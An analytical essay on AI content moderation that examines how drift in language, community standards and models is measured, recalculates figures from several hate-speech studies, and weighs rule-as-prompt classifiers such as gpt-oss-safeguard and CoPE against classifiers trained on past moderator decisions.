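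Errors on memes are harder to explain. GPT-5.2 was shown the whole meme, which suggests it failed to understand the joke, but the labels also rely on a debatable standard of what is acceptable. A better test would first ask the model what the joke means and then whether it is acceptable. This would distinguish a model that missed the reference to the buried wife from one that understood it and judged the joke acceptable.

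A system that lacks a fact it needs to judge a post should ask for that fact or pass the post to a moderator. Snoswell and colleagues' survey found that few tests reward this. In Chance and colleagues' study, annotators could leave a question blank, and those working on the b-word did so for about 12% of the required answers. Chance and Chang's prompts didn't let the models leave a question blank, so a model that needed to see the rest of the thread had to guess.

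## Drift and how much of it has been measured

The tests of slurs, codes and jokes were each run at a single point in time. If someone repeated them a year later and the scores fell, people might have started posting different things or judging the same things differently, or the company might have changed the model. The remedy depends on the cause. New training examples help with new slang, for instance, but not with an update that made the model stricter.

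### Language drift, standard drift and model drift

Let x be a post as members understand it, including its context and what its words convey. P(x) is how common such posts are. P(y|x) is the probability that a member who sees x gives the verdict y, such as "remove", and f(x) is the model's verdict.

- Language drift is a change in P(x).
- Standard drift is a change in P(y|x) for some post x.
- Model drift is a change in f(x) for some post x that nobody intended.

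The model's error rate depends on all of these:

error = Σ P(x) · P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

The formula multiplies how common each post is by the chance that a member disagrees with the model about it, then adds up the results. A model that never changes can therefore get worse if members' judgements or the mix of posts changes.

The table uses invented numbers to show this for 100 comments containing "gammon" in a large general forum. The model at first treats the word as a reference to food and keeps every comment.

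| | Comments about ham | Insults | Insults that members want removed | Comments the model removes | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 95 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019, after language drift | 40 | 60 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2021, after standard drift | 40 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 2021, after model drift | 40 | 60 | 42 | 100 | 58 |

Between 2015 and 2019 the word becomes a popular insult, but members still want only a fifth of the insults removed. By 2021 they use the word as before but have lost patience with it. Then an update makes the model remove every comment containing the word, including recipes, although members still use and view the word as they did before the update.

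Researchers rarely have x. They usually have only the text, and the same text can express different things. If w is the text, then

P(y|w) = Σ P(x|w) · P(y|x)

where the sum runs over everything the text could mean. If members begin to reject "Look at that gammon", the word may have changed its meaning, which alters P(x|w), or members may have become less tolerant, which alters P(y|x). A dataset of bare texts with dates can't separate the two. The earlier estimate of how fast old examples go stale needed a rate of change in correct verdicts, and that rate was an assumption because nobody had a measured one to use.

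### Repeating the same texts

Changes in f(x) are the easiest to measure, because a researcher can send a model the same text repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, they started a new round in which they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the same saved version of each page, and counted refusals.

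Refusals were rare, at 1.2–3.9% depending on the model. But in August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Since the pages stayed the same, language drift can't explain the new refusals.

The researchers changed their procedure on 15 August, when they began to shorten long pages and try again if a model had refused because of length. That should have reduced refusals, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. They found refusals by searching for phrases the models had used in the first round, so they could have missed refusals that were worded differently.

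Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI intended these changes. If it did, they were policy decisions rather than model drift, but they would be just as unexpected for a forum that used the model. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia page is also different from judging a post. A forum could apply the same method to moderation by running a few hundred stored comments through its classifier every week.

### Six years of Reddit posts

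Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on about 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a collection of online attacks in Singapore. Each model classified each post as either "respectful" or "toxic". For each year, the researchers calculated separate F1 scores for the hateful posts and the others.

GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts, while nearly all improved on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that the models don't handle changes in hate speech well, and suggest that they rely too much on older associations.

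A common way to look for drift is to test a model on posts from successive periods. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) recommends this and treats a significant drop in performance on newer posts as a strong sign that the data have drifted and need updating.

One reason for doubt is that GPT-4o's training cutoff is later than all the posts, so the test doesn't show how well a model performs on language from after its cutoff.

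### How much of the fall is due to the mix of posts

F1 also depends on what share of the posts are hateful, which can be calculated from the published scores. Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't make the following calculation.

One of their models, FLAN-T5-small, labels every post "respectful", so its recall on harmless posts is 100% and its precision equals the share of posts that are harmless, n. Its F1 on harmless posts is therefore 2n/(1 + n). The published F1 for 2017 is 0.6708, which gives n = 0.505, so 49.5% of the posts were hateful. For 2022 it is 0.8278, so 29.4% were hateful.

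FLAN-T5-small sometimes fails to give a usable answer, so these shares could be slightly off. Scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, used as a check, imply that at most 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and at most 30% in 2022.

Suppose a model finds a share h of the hateful posts and wrongly flags a share a of the harmless ones. If p is the hateful share, its F1 on hateful posts is

F1 = 2ph / (ph + p + (1 − p)a)

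As p falls, there are fewer hateful posts to find and more harmless ones to flag by mistake, so F1 falls even if the model treats each kind of post as before. Combining the hateful share with GPT-4o's two published scores gives its h and a for each year.

| Year | Hateful share | Hateful posts found (h) | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (a) | Published F1 | F1 with 2017's h and a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
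| 2017 | 49.5% | 81% | 31% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2018 | 38.4% | 88% | 36% | 0.713 | 0.702 |
| 2019 | 33.2% | 87% | 36% | 0.674 | 0.666 |
| 2020 | 31.7% | 81% | 34% | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| 2021 | 30.5% | 85% | 37% | 0.631 | 0.644 |
| 2022 | 29.4% | 81% | 36% | 0.603 | 0.635 |

If GPT-4o's error rates had not changed, its score would still have dropped from 0.762 to 0.635, which is about four fifths of the published fall. GPT-4o correctly identified the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. The only sign of decline is that it wrongly flagged 36% of harmless posts in 2022, up from 31% in 2017.

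Even that difference may be due to chance. The 2017 scores are consistent with a set of only 120 posts, about half of them hateful. If the set was that size and mix, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 18 of 60 harmless posts (30%), and a rate measured on 60 posts can easily be off by ten percentage points. From 2018 on, the false alarm rate stays between 34% and 37%, with no clear trend.

The effect is clearer in mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use as their example of long-term decline because its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. By the same calculation, the model found 49% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 44% of harmless ones in both years, so its whole decline comes from hateful posts making up a smaller share of the later data.

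The results for FLAN-T5-large are less clear. It found 79% of hateful posts in 2017 and 70% in 2022, and its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 45%. The change in the mix of hateful and non-hateful posts alone would have lowered its F1 from 0.72 to about 0.57, but the published score is 0.50. Part of the further drop may reflect real difficulty with newer posts, although the small 2017 sample makes this uncertain too.

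A fall in the hateful share is technically language drift, because P(x) has changed, provided that the fall happened on Reddit and didn't come from how the researchers selected posts. But Di Bonaventura and colleagues mean a different kind of drift, in which a model keeps interpreting "gammon" as ham. More examples of recent slang wouldn't help a model handle a fall in the hateful share, but raising the threshold for flagging a post might.

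Researchers often try to avoid the problem by using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of models for hate speech moderation, uses it because the hateful share in its test sets ranges from 24% to 69%. Macro-F1 gives both kinds of post equal weight, but each F1 score still depends on the share of posts that are hateful. If GPT-4o's error rates had stayed constant, its macro-F1 would still have fallen from 0.75 to 0.71; the published scores give 0.67. Reporting h and a separately for each year would be better, since a fall in the share of hateful posts does not by itself change either.

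### Replacing a word with a newer one

In their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair mean the same thing, so a model should give them the same verdict, but one contains a word or phrase that emerged between 2020 and 2023. Some of these are new terms, such as "long covid", some combine existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and others are old words with a new sense, such as "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel.

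GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the pairs. Six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%, and FLAN-T5-large had the highest rate, at 16%. Perspective API changed only 2.9% of its verdicts and also had the highest macro-F1. Four models never changed a verdict, but three of them gave every sentence the same label, and the fourth, DeepSeek LLM, hardly ever gave a usable answer.

This design has an advantage over the first experiment: both sentences in a pair have the same correct label, so the mix of labels can't distort the comparison. But it doesn't control for ordinary rewording. GPT-4o might also change its verdict on one pair in eleven if the replacement were a common word from 1990. If newness were the problem, the newest words should produce more changes, especially in models with early training cutoffs. GPT-3.5's cutoff is September 2021, yet it changed its verdict on 12% of pairs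 with words from 2020, 22% for 2021 and 12% for 2022.

The experiment also has little to do with new insults, because only about 21 of its 341 sentences were hateful. This estimate comes from the Moderation API's results: it called every sentence harmless, and its macro-F1 of 0.484 implies that about 94% of them were. Most of the changed verdicts must therefore concern harmless sentences. A model that takes "ice" to mean frozen water can still correctly call the sentence respectful, but the same kind of mistake with "gammon" would let an insult through.

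### Do ordinary benchmarks predict performance over time?

Most hate speech benchmarks are static, meaning their posts have no dates and never change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four static benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from their own experiments. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The eight coefficients range from −0.31 to 0.19, and the researchers conclude that static benchmarks do not reliably predict performance over time.

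All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. For the benchmark HateCheck and the Reddit posts, for example, the coefficient is −0.27 and the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 models, these results are compatible with a weak positive relationship. The paper contrasts them with an average coefficient of 0.36 between pairs of static benchmarks. However, the intervals for four of those six pairs also include zero, and a single pair with a coefficient of 0.86 accounts for much of the average.

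A more serious problem is that the coefficients don't match the scores in the same paper. Ranking the models by their average score on the Reddit posts and by their HateCheck score gives a Spearman coefficient of about +0.70, not −0.27. The other three benchmarks give coefficients between +0.66 and +0.75. The four models with the lowest averages on the Reddit posts are all among the bottom five on HateCheck, which also points to a positive correlation. The coefficient between HateCheck and Dynabench, both static benchmarks, is about 0.93 instead of the published 0.39. The error therefore probably lies in how the researchers computed the coefficients.

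If the published scores are right, models that do well on static benchmarks also tend to do well on dated Reddit posts. This correlation doesn't establish that static benchmarks predict future performance. A weak model does badly on almost any test, and a ranking of 20 very different models doesn't show how much worse any one of them will do when an insult changes.

### A decade of Persian tweets

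A newer test covers more years. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. They picked half at random and used an existing classifier to pick the other half, so that it covered the whole range from clearly harmless to clearly hateful. Three native speakers labelled each tweet.

The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for GPT-5 without special training and for two versions of Llama 3 trained on Persian hate speech.

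| Model | 2013 | 2022 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 90.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3, trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 | 57.9 | 88.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3, trained on tweets from every year | 64.0 | 90.3 | 79.0 |

Here the models do badly on *old* tweets, and most of the difference seems to come from the early tweets being harder. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that the Llama model trained on recent tweets does worse on earlier ones because the language has changed. That could plausibly explain part of the gap, but a model that had also trained on tweets from 2013 (last row) scored only about 6 points higher on that year, and its own gap between 2013 and 2022 was still 26 points.

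The mix of tweets also changes here. The paper gives the proportion of hateful tweets as 5.9% in 2013, the earliest year, and 15.6% in the peak year. Since 31% of the whole set is hateful, these figures must be each year's share of all the hateful tweets. With 1,000 tweets a year, they imply that about 18% of the tweets from 2013 and 48% of those from the peak year were hateful.

This time the mix of hateful and harmless tweets explains much less. If half the tweets in 2022 were hateful, GPT-5 would get roughly its published score by misjudging about 9% of the hateful tweets and 9% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and 18% hateful tweets, as in 2013, it would score about 86, but it actually scored 59.9. So GPT-5 did judge the 2013 tweets less accurately, though this comparison doesn't show why. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, partly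 because they mentioned more names.

Gradual drift is a poor explanation for GPT-5's scores, which were 82.3 in 2020, 69.7 in 2021 and 90.6 in 2022. Language rarely changes that much in one year and then changes back the next. The low score in 2021 is more likely due to difficult topics that year or a small sample.

*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a design that accounts for some years being harder than others. Researchers train versions of the same model up to different dates, test each version on later periods, and average the scores by the time between the end of training and the test. A difficult year such as 2021 would count as one year away for one version and four years away for another, so its difficulty wouldn't look like an effect of time. The Reddit experiment can't do this because most of its models have only one version.

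Averages over all posts, like averages over a whole vocabulary, can hide important changes. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for monitoring toxicity classifiers, points out that a classifier may miss more and more harmful posts while the overall text changes very little. The proposed system therefore also monitors harmful posts separately and estimates the risk of missing them.

### A list of words that became insults

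To test a model on changes like the one in "gammon", researchers need to know which words have changed. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 19 English words that gained an insulting sense and kept a harmless one, with definitions of both senses. The words include "snowflake", "curry", "tart", "pansy" and "karen".

The researchers started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive terms. They kept words that had both harmless and derogatory definitions and that appeared in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then gave a small language model each word's definitions, without the word itself, and discarded the words it didn't classify as having both kinds of meaning. This left 522 words.

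Next, two Gemini 3 models judged whether each word was offensive, first as a linguist from the early 20th century and then as a modern expert on online language. A word counted as changed if the two judgements differed. Each model did this ten times, and the researchers kept the 23 words that counted as changed at least once for both models. They then removed four of these by hand, including "troll" and "stan".

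This filter is not very reliable. Two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, and runs of different models by about 5%. As a check, the researchers tracked five words they already knew had changed, and all five survived. But one of them, "snowflake", appeared in the historical linguist's prompt as an example of a word that was *not* offensive, so its survival is weak evidence that the method works.

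All 19 words moved from harmless to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed abuse and the modern posts come largely from extremist forums. Because no word moved the other way, the list can't be used to test whether a model recognises a reclaimed slur. Nor can it be used to date the changes, because there is a 37-year gap between the two collections. The list is also incomplete, since it omits "gammon".

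Franzese and colleagues haven't yet used the list to test any classifier, but the paired senses would make a good test. One could write a harmless and an insulting sentence for each word and measure how often a model flags the first and misses the second. A model that flags both is treating the word as an insult regardless of context, while one that flags neither is detecting only the older, harmless sense. With 19 words, the test would need many sentences for each, and its results might not apply to the next word whose meaning changes.

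### Changing values in 40 countries

Standard drift has to be measured differently, by having people judge the same thing at different times. The World Values Survey does this by asking people in many countries the same questions every few years, about matters such as religion, obedience, national pride and what they consider justifiable. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares the survey's results in 40 countries with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each country had taken part in the survey at least three times between about 1999 and 2023.

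Each model estimated what share of a country's population would choose each possible answer to ten survey items. The researchers asked ten times and averaged the estimates. They placed the survey results and the models' estimates on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to a concern with self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality.

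When asked about a country with no year specified, all four models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. The average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, on a map where a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. The models did worse on how a country's position had changed over time.

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of real change captured, in countries that moved steadily | Timing signal |
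|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 0.45 | +0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 0.58 | None clear |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0.68 | None clear |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0.56 | +0.123 |

Daryani and colleagues measured lag by finding which survey round was closest to each model's estimate. Among the 36 countries with measurable change, the latest round was closest in about 57% of countries for Gemini and Qwen, but in only 36% for Claude.

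This measure can overstate the lag. Even if a model's picture of a country is up to date, its estimates will sometimes match an earlier round more closely by chance, and there is no later round for them to match, so these errors can only increase the lag. Measured in survey rounds, the average lag was 0.67 to 0.97. Choosing one of each country's rounds at random would give about 1.2, not much more than Claude's figure. The estimates weren't random, since on average they fit the latest round best and older rounds progressively worse. But a lag of "seven years" doesn't mean that Claude's estimates accurately describe each country as it was seven years before the survey.

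However, the lag is measured from the latest survey, not from today. Many countries last took part around 2018, so their values may have changed again since, and nobody can tell from these data whether the models reflect any such change.

The share of change captured is based on ten countries whose survey results moved steadily in one direction, such as Germany, Brazil and Thailand. Here the models received both the country and the year. A value of 1 would mean that a model's answers shifted as much as the survey results. For the typical country, Claude's answers shifted less than half as much. All four models exaggerated the change in the four countries whose results had hardly moved, though four countries are too few to prove much.

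### When the change happened

Most countries in the sample became more secular and more concerned with self-expression. A model could therefore get the direction of change right for most of them by predicting the same shift for every country, without using any information about a particular country's history.

Daryani and colleagues tested whether a model's path reflects when a country changed. They first compared each step in the path with the country's real step over the same years, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Then they shuffled the model's steps to pair them with the wrong periods, for example comparing its change from 2005 to 2012 with the country's real change from 2012 to 2017. If the path does reflect the timing, its steps should fit better when paired with the right periods.

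Gemini's steps fit better by 0.123 and Claude's by 0.085, though Claude's confidence interval starts at 0.001. GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. Qwen had captured the most change in countries that moved steadily, so it apparently applied the general trend liberally without capturing when changes happened.

A country with three surveys has only two steps, so the only way to shuffle them is to swap them. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT also showed a signal, and Gemini's signal rose to 0.204. When the researchers instead left out nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's signal remained clear. Gemini was the only one of the four models with a signal in every version of the test.

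Survey results reversed direction in six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, giving 24 combinations of country and model across four models. In seven of these, the model's path turned sharply at the right survey. Daryani and colleagues also required the path to cover at least half the real distance, and only four combinations did: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

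Reversals matter for moderation because a model that extends the general trend will be most wrong when a community's norms reverse. If a forum grew steadily more tolerant of crude jokes for ten years and then became less tolerant, such a model would keep predicting more tolerance.

Telling the models the date didn't help much. When Daryani and colleagues added the year of the latest survey to a question about a country, the average error changed by less than 0.01 units for every model. They note that the models may still contain the right information but fail to use it when given a date. Adding "It is now 2026" to a prompt probably won't improve a model's picture of current values.

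### From national surveys to forums

National surveys have two clear advantages over collections of posts. The wording of a survey question stays the same, so a change in the answers is good evidence of a change in P(y|x), unless people have come to understand the question differently. Surveys also cover the whole adult population, not just the people who post most.

But a forum's members aren't a sample of the nation, and they may have joined because they disagree with most of the country. Like Ofcom's research, the survey records people's own views, not what they expect of each other. A Brexit forum and a cooking forum in the same country could have the same average views on religion and obedience but react very differently to "gammon".

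Another limit is that the surveys are typically five to seven years apart, so they could miss a forum norm that changed and changed back in between. Daryani and colleagues also didn't ask the models to judge anything. A model with an outdated picture of Germany might still judge a German forum's posts well if it could see how members had reacted to similar ones.

This result is most relevant when a model has to rely on its general picture of what people accept. National values change slowly and are heavily documented, yet the models captured only about half of the change in countries whose values shifted steadily. They are unlikely to do better on a small forum that few people have written about.

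A forum could copy the survey's method on a small scale by storing perhaps 200 posts with their threads and pictures, and asking a random selection of members to judge the same posts every year. A change in their verdicts larger than sampling error would indicate drift in standards, as long as the posts still meant the same to them. Running the classifier on the same posts would show whether it had changed too. Fixed posts can't contain new words, so the forum would also need to test the classifier on a fresh sample of posts each month and count missed insults and false alarms separately.

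## Giving the model the written rule at the time of judgement

Suppose the yearly survey shows that members of the politics forum no longer tolerate "gammon", and the moderators extend their written rule to cover insults about complexion. The forum's classifier still applies the old rule. How quickly the moderators can update it depends on whether the rule is in the classifier's weights or in its prompt.

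### Two ways to apply a changed rule

A classifier with fixed categories calculates its verdict, f(x), from the post x alone. The rule affects that verdict only through the training examples, which people labelled by applying the rule. With policy-as-prompt, the model also takes the text of the rule, r, as input and calculates f(r, x).

| Stage | Classifier with fixed categories | Policy-as-prompt |
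|---|---|---|
| Preparation | People label thousands of posts by the rule, and engineers train a model on the labels | The operator writes the rule as an instruction |
| A post arrives | The model receives the post | The model receives the rule and the post |
| Output | A score for each category chosen before training, such as "hate" | A verdict under this rule, sometimes with reasons |
| The rule changes | People relabel the posts, and engineers retrain the model | The operator edits the text |

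The second method needs no retraining because the model has already learned to compare a text with an instruction, and a new rule is a different instruction. Moderators can also test a draft rule by running last month's comments through the model under both the current rule and the draft, then reading the comments whose verdicts differ. If the model has not learned that "gammon" is used as an insult, the rule can include a definition.

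Fast updates are more useful to a company that serves hundreds of forums than to a single platform. The company can use one model for all the forums and change only the prompt, whereas a single platform's hate speech rule changes in substance only about once every two years.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for this purpose that anyone can download and run. It comes in two sizes, 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and OpenAI says the larger fits on a single H100, a powerful data-centre processor.

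According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator puts the rule in the system message, which is the part of the prompt for standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the operator requested, such as 0 or 1, or the number of the broken rule. When a verdict looks odd, a moderator can read the reasoning for clues.

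The guide recommends a rule with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few borderline examples. It advises against words like "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. According to early tests, the best length is 400–600 tokens (roughly 300–450 English words).

OpenAI also found that putting several policies in one prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. The median subreddit has seven rules. If each were written at the recommended length, moderators would have to either put all 2,800–4,200 tokens in one prompt and accept the loss, or run the model seven times on every comment.

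According to the guide, a classifier trained on thousands of examples will still probably perform its own task better, faster and more cheaply. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that its reasoning model examines. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether an operator values accuracy under the old rule more than quick adoption of the new one. The model card contains no accuracy figures that would help an operator compare them.

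### How CoPE learns to follow a rule

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model with the same purpose. The two lead researchers co-founded Zentropi, whose labelling platform uses CoPE, so they have a commercial interest in the results, although anyone can download the model for free.

A model can appear to follow a rule while ignoring it. Most hate speech rules forbid roughly the same posts, so a model that has learned generally what people find hateful will usually give the right verdict without using the rule. It will misjudge posts when a forum's rule is unusually strict, lenient or specific.

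CoPE's makers tried to prevent this with "contradictory example training", which pairs the same post with several rules that require different verdicts. The invented rules below illustrate this for the post "Look at that gammon, pink all over" under a picture of a man.

| Rule in the prompt | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Remove only threats of violence | Keep |
| Remove remarks that mock a person's appearance | Remove |
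| Remove remarks that mock a person's appearance, unless they concern complexion | Keep |
| Remove comparisons between people and food | Remove |

A model that ignores the rule gives the same verdict all four times and is right only twice. More generally, if a share q of the rules require removal, such a model is right at most q or 1 − q of the time, whichever is larger, so a model that does better must be using the text of the rule.

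The training data covers seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (incivility towards others in the conversation). For each subject, the team wrote a moderately strict rule and four stricter or more lenient versions. For some subjects they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, which produced about 15–25 rules per subject.

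### Where CoPE's labels come from

Having people label every post under every rule would have taken a very long time. The team used a method they call "binocular labelling":

1. A person writes a rule, and Claude 3 Opus rewords it while keeping the meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
3. People review only the posts whose two labels differ, correct those labels and make the rule clearer.
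4. The team repeats this until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

Comparing the labels SafetyKit assigns under two wordings of a rule is an efficient way to find ambiguous wording. But when SafetyKit misreads both versions in the same way, the labels match and nobody reviews them. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear rule as one that independent human readers would apply almost identically, while this procedure measures how consistently one machine applies two wordings.

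The team tested CoPE on posts and rules kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores. The paper omits the fixed-category models on subjects their categories don't cover.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | LlamaGuard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zentropi's test | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech, outside test | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity, Zentropi's test | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
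| Sexual content, Zentropi's test | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm, Zentropi's test | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Harassment, Zentropi's test | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.52 | – |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, which is impressive for a model with 9 billion parameters. However, the labels in Zentropi's tests seem to come from the same process as CoPE's training labels, so CoPE may have had an advantage from learning SafetyKit's labelling habits. On the outside test, the public benchmark Ethos, it was only one or two points ahead of the models with fixed categories.

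Following the rule could still be useful despite that small lead, because Ethos probably uses a fairly ordinary idea of hate speech, which the other models have already learned. CoPE's advantage should be largest for unusual rules, but the only evidence about those comes from Zentropi. The new rules in Zentropi's tests were also variations on the seven training subjects, so the results are weak evidence of how well CoPE would apply a forum's rule on spoilers or self-promotion. The paper claims results for all seven subjects but gives no table for violent threats or drug sales.

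CoPE gives a verdict in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, another data-centre processor. That is fast enough to check posts soon after they appear. But Chakrabarti and colleagues also write that a model slower than 100 milliseconds can't filter content in real time, and CoPE may not meet this limit. They say CoPE is about 1% of the size of a frontier model, which can only be an estimate for GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't published that model's size.

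CoPE's training rules also limit what it can be expected to do. The team used only English text and left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what an author intended. Exceptions for irony or reclaimed slurs often depend on intention. The emphasis on precise rules may also help explain why CoPE misapplied Snapchat's short, general rule in Karg's test.

### The case that the technical problem is largely solved

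In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that platforms can no longer blame technical difficulty for much of the harm they allow. In his experience, the hardest part of moderation was getting a machine to apply a fine human distinction consistently, not handling the number of posts. Platforms wrote a new rule, then waited months for new labels and a retrained model, so enforcement was always behind. A model that takes the rule as input removes this delay, and writing a clear rule becomes the slowest step.

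His example is a labeller for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. Users had been making such requests to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, on a large scale. In January 2026, Willner described to Zentropi's system what he wanted to catch and supplied real examples from X. He had a solid draft in half an hour and spent another half hour on difficult cases. He reports that the labeller catches one-word commands, euphemisms, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages, but ignores requests for new pictures of fictional characters. He concludes that platforms still allowing this abuse do so by choice.

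The argument is fairly convincing for this harm. Even an imperfect filter would stop many requests, and an operator could improve it by editing the rule. But Willner gives no error rates, and he hadn't tried the labeller on a second set of examples, where he expected lower accuracy. Its performance in languages other than English is especially uncertain, because CoPE's training and published tests used only English.

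It is also an unusually easy case. Willner points out that the requests follow distinctive patterns and that users hardly try to disguise them. A request usually contains everything needed to judge it, and few people would defend it. "Gammon" differs in all these respects.

Willner accepts that some things remain hard, including evaluation, performance in many languages and rules as subjective as "this feels creepy". He therefore claims that a machine can apply a rule quickly and cheaply when people broadly agree on what the rule means. The evidence for that is reasonably good. Whether it solves most of moderation depends on how often people agree, and on whether moderators actually judge by the written rule.

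### Cases the rule leaves open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, and he called this feature of rules "open texture". Whoever decides a doubtful case has to make a choice, because the wording doesn't settle it.

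Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. Suppose veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe may not apply to it.

The forum's rule against attacks on people for their race or age has both problems. Its wording doesn't settle whether "gammon" is such an attack, and its purpose hardly covers someone who repeats the insult to complain about it.

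A defender of policy-as-prompt can reply that operators should write better rules. This helps with known cases, since moderators can state that "gammon" counts as an insult about complexion and that quoting the word does not. Chakrabarti and colleagues even see the demand for precision as a possible benefit, because it forces people to state their criteria openly.

But Hart's problem returns with every case that the rule's writers didn't foresee, such as an insult coined after they wrote it. A precise rule can also defeat its own purpose. A model could apply "Remove every comment containing the word gammon" consistently and still remove recipes along with insults. Operators therefore need to check both whether the model applies the wording faithfully and whether its verdicts are acceptable.

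### Criteria that moderators don't write down

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models given a subreddit's written rules with models trained on its past moderation decisions. It used comments collected from 97 subreddits in 2016 and 2017, and moderators had removed half of these comments. BERT, a small and fairly old language model, was trained separately on each subreddit's decisions, with a median of about 18,000 examples per subreddit, while ChatGPT had no such training.

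| Model and information | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, told only that the comment is from Reddit | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 |
| BERT, trained on the subreddit's past decisions | 0.81 |

ChatGPT did no better with the rules than with the name alone. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because most violations are things like abuse and spam, which ChatGPT recognises without being given a rule, and because the more specific rules don't show how moderators apply them.

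The comparison between the name and the rules is flawed, however, because ChatGPT answered a different question in each case. With the name, it had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment. With the rules, it had to decide whether they prohibited the comment, and the prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the name. A model could apply the rules correctly and still not match what moderators did. Kim and colleagues also don't say when they collected the rules. If they used later versions, ChatGPT was applying rules that moderators in 2016 had never seen.

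BERT's lead is harder to dismiss, and results from two subreddits suggest a possible reason for it. In r/fantasyfootball, BERT scored 0.82, while ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the subreddit's name and 0.48 when given its rules. Phrases such as "should I use" made removal more likely there, apparently because the forum bans separate threads about a member's own team. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, and the researchers think the moderators considered it unhelpful to the discussion. A newcomer couldn't easily infer that such criticism would be removed from "Be civil" or a rule against low-quality comments.

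Moderators apply some unwritten criteria that a model shouldn't copy. The researchers trained classifiers for 60 subreddits and tested them on 50 artificial comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50 comments. In about a sixth of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word, although this rate is inflated because the researchers deliberately chose the data so that half of it was removed comments.

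If moderators tend to delete complaints about themselves, a classifier trained on their decisions will do the same. A model given only the written rules would be less likely to delete them, so its disagreement with the moderators could be an advantage. The disagreement also gives the forum a chance to decide whether it wants a rule against discussing moderators.

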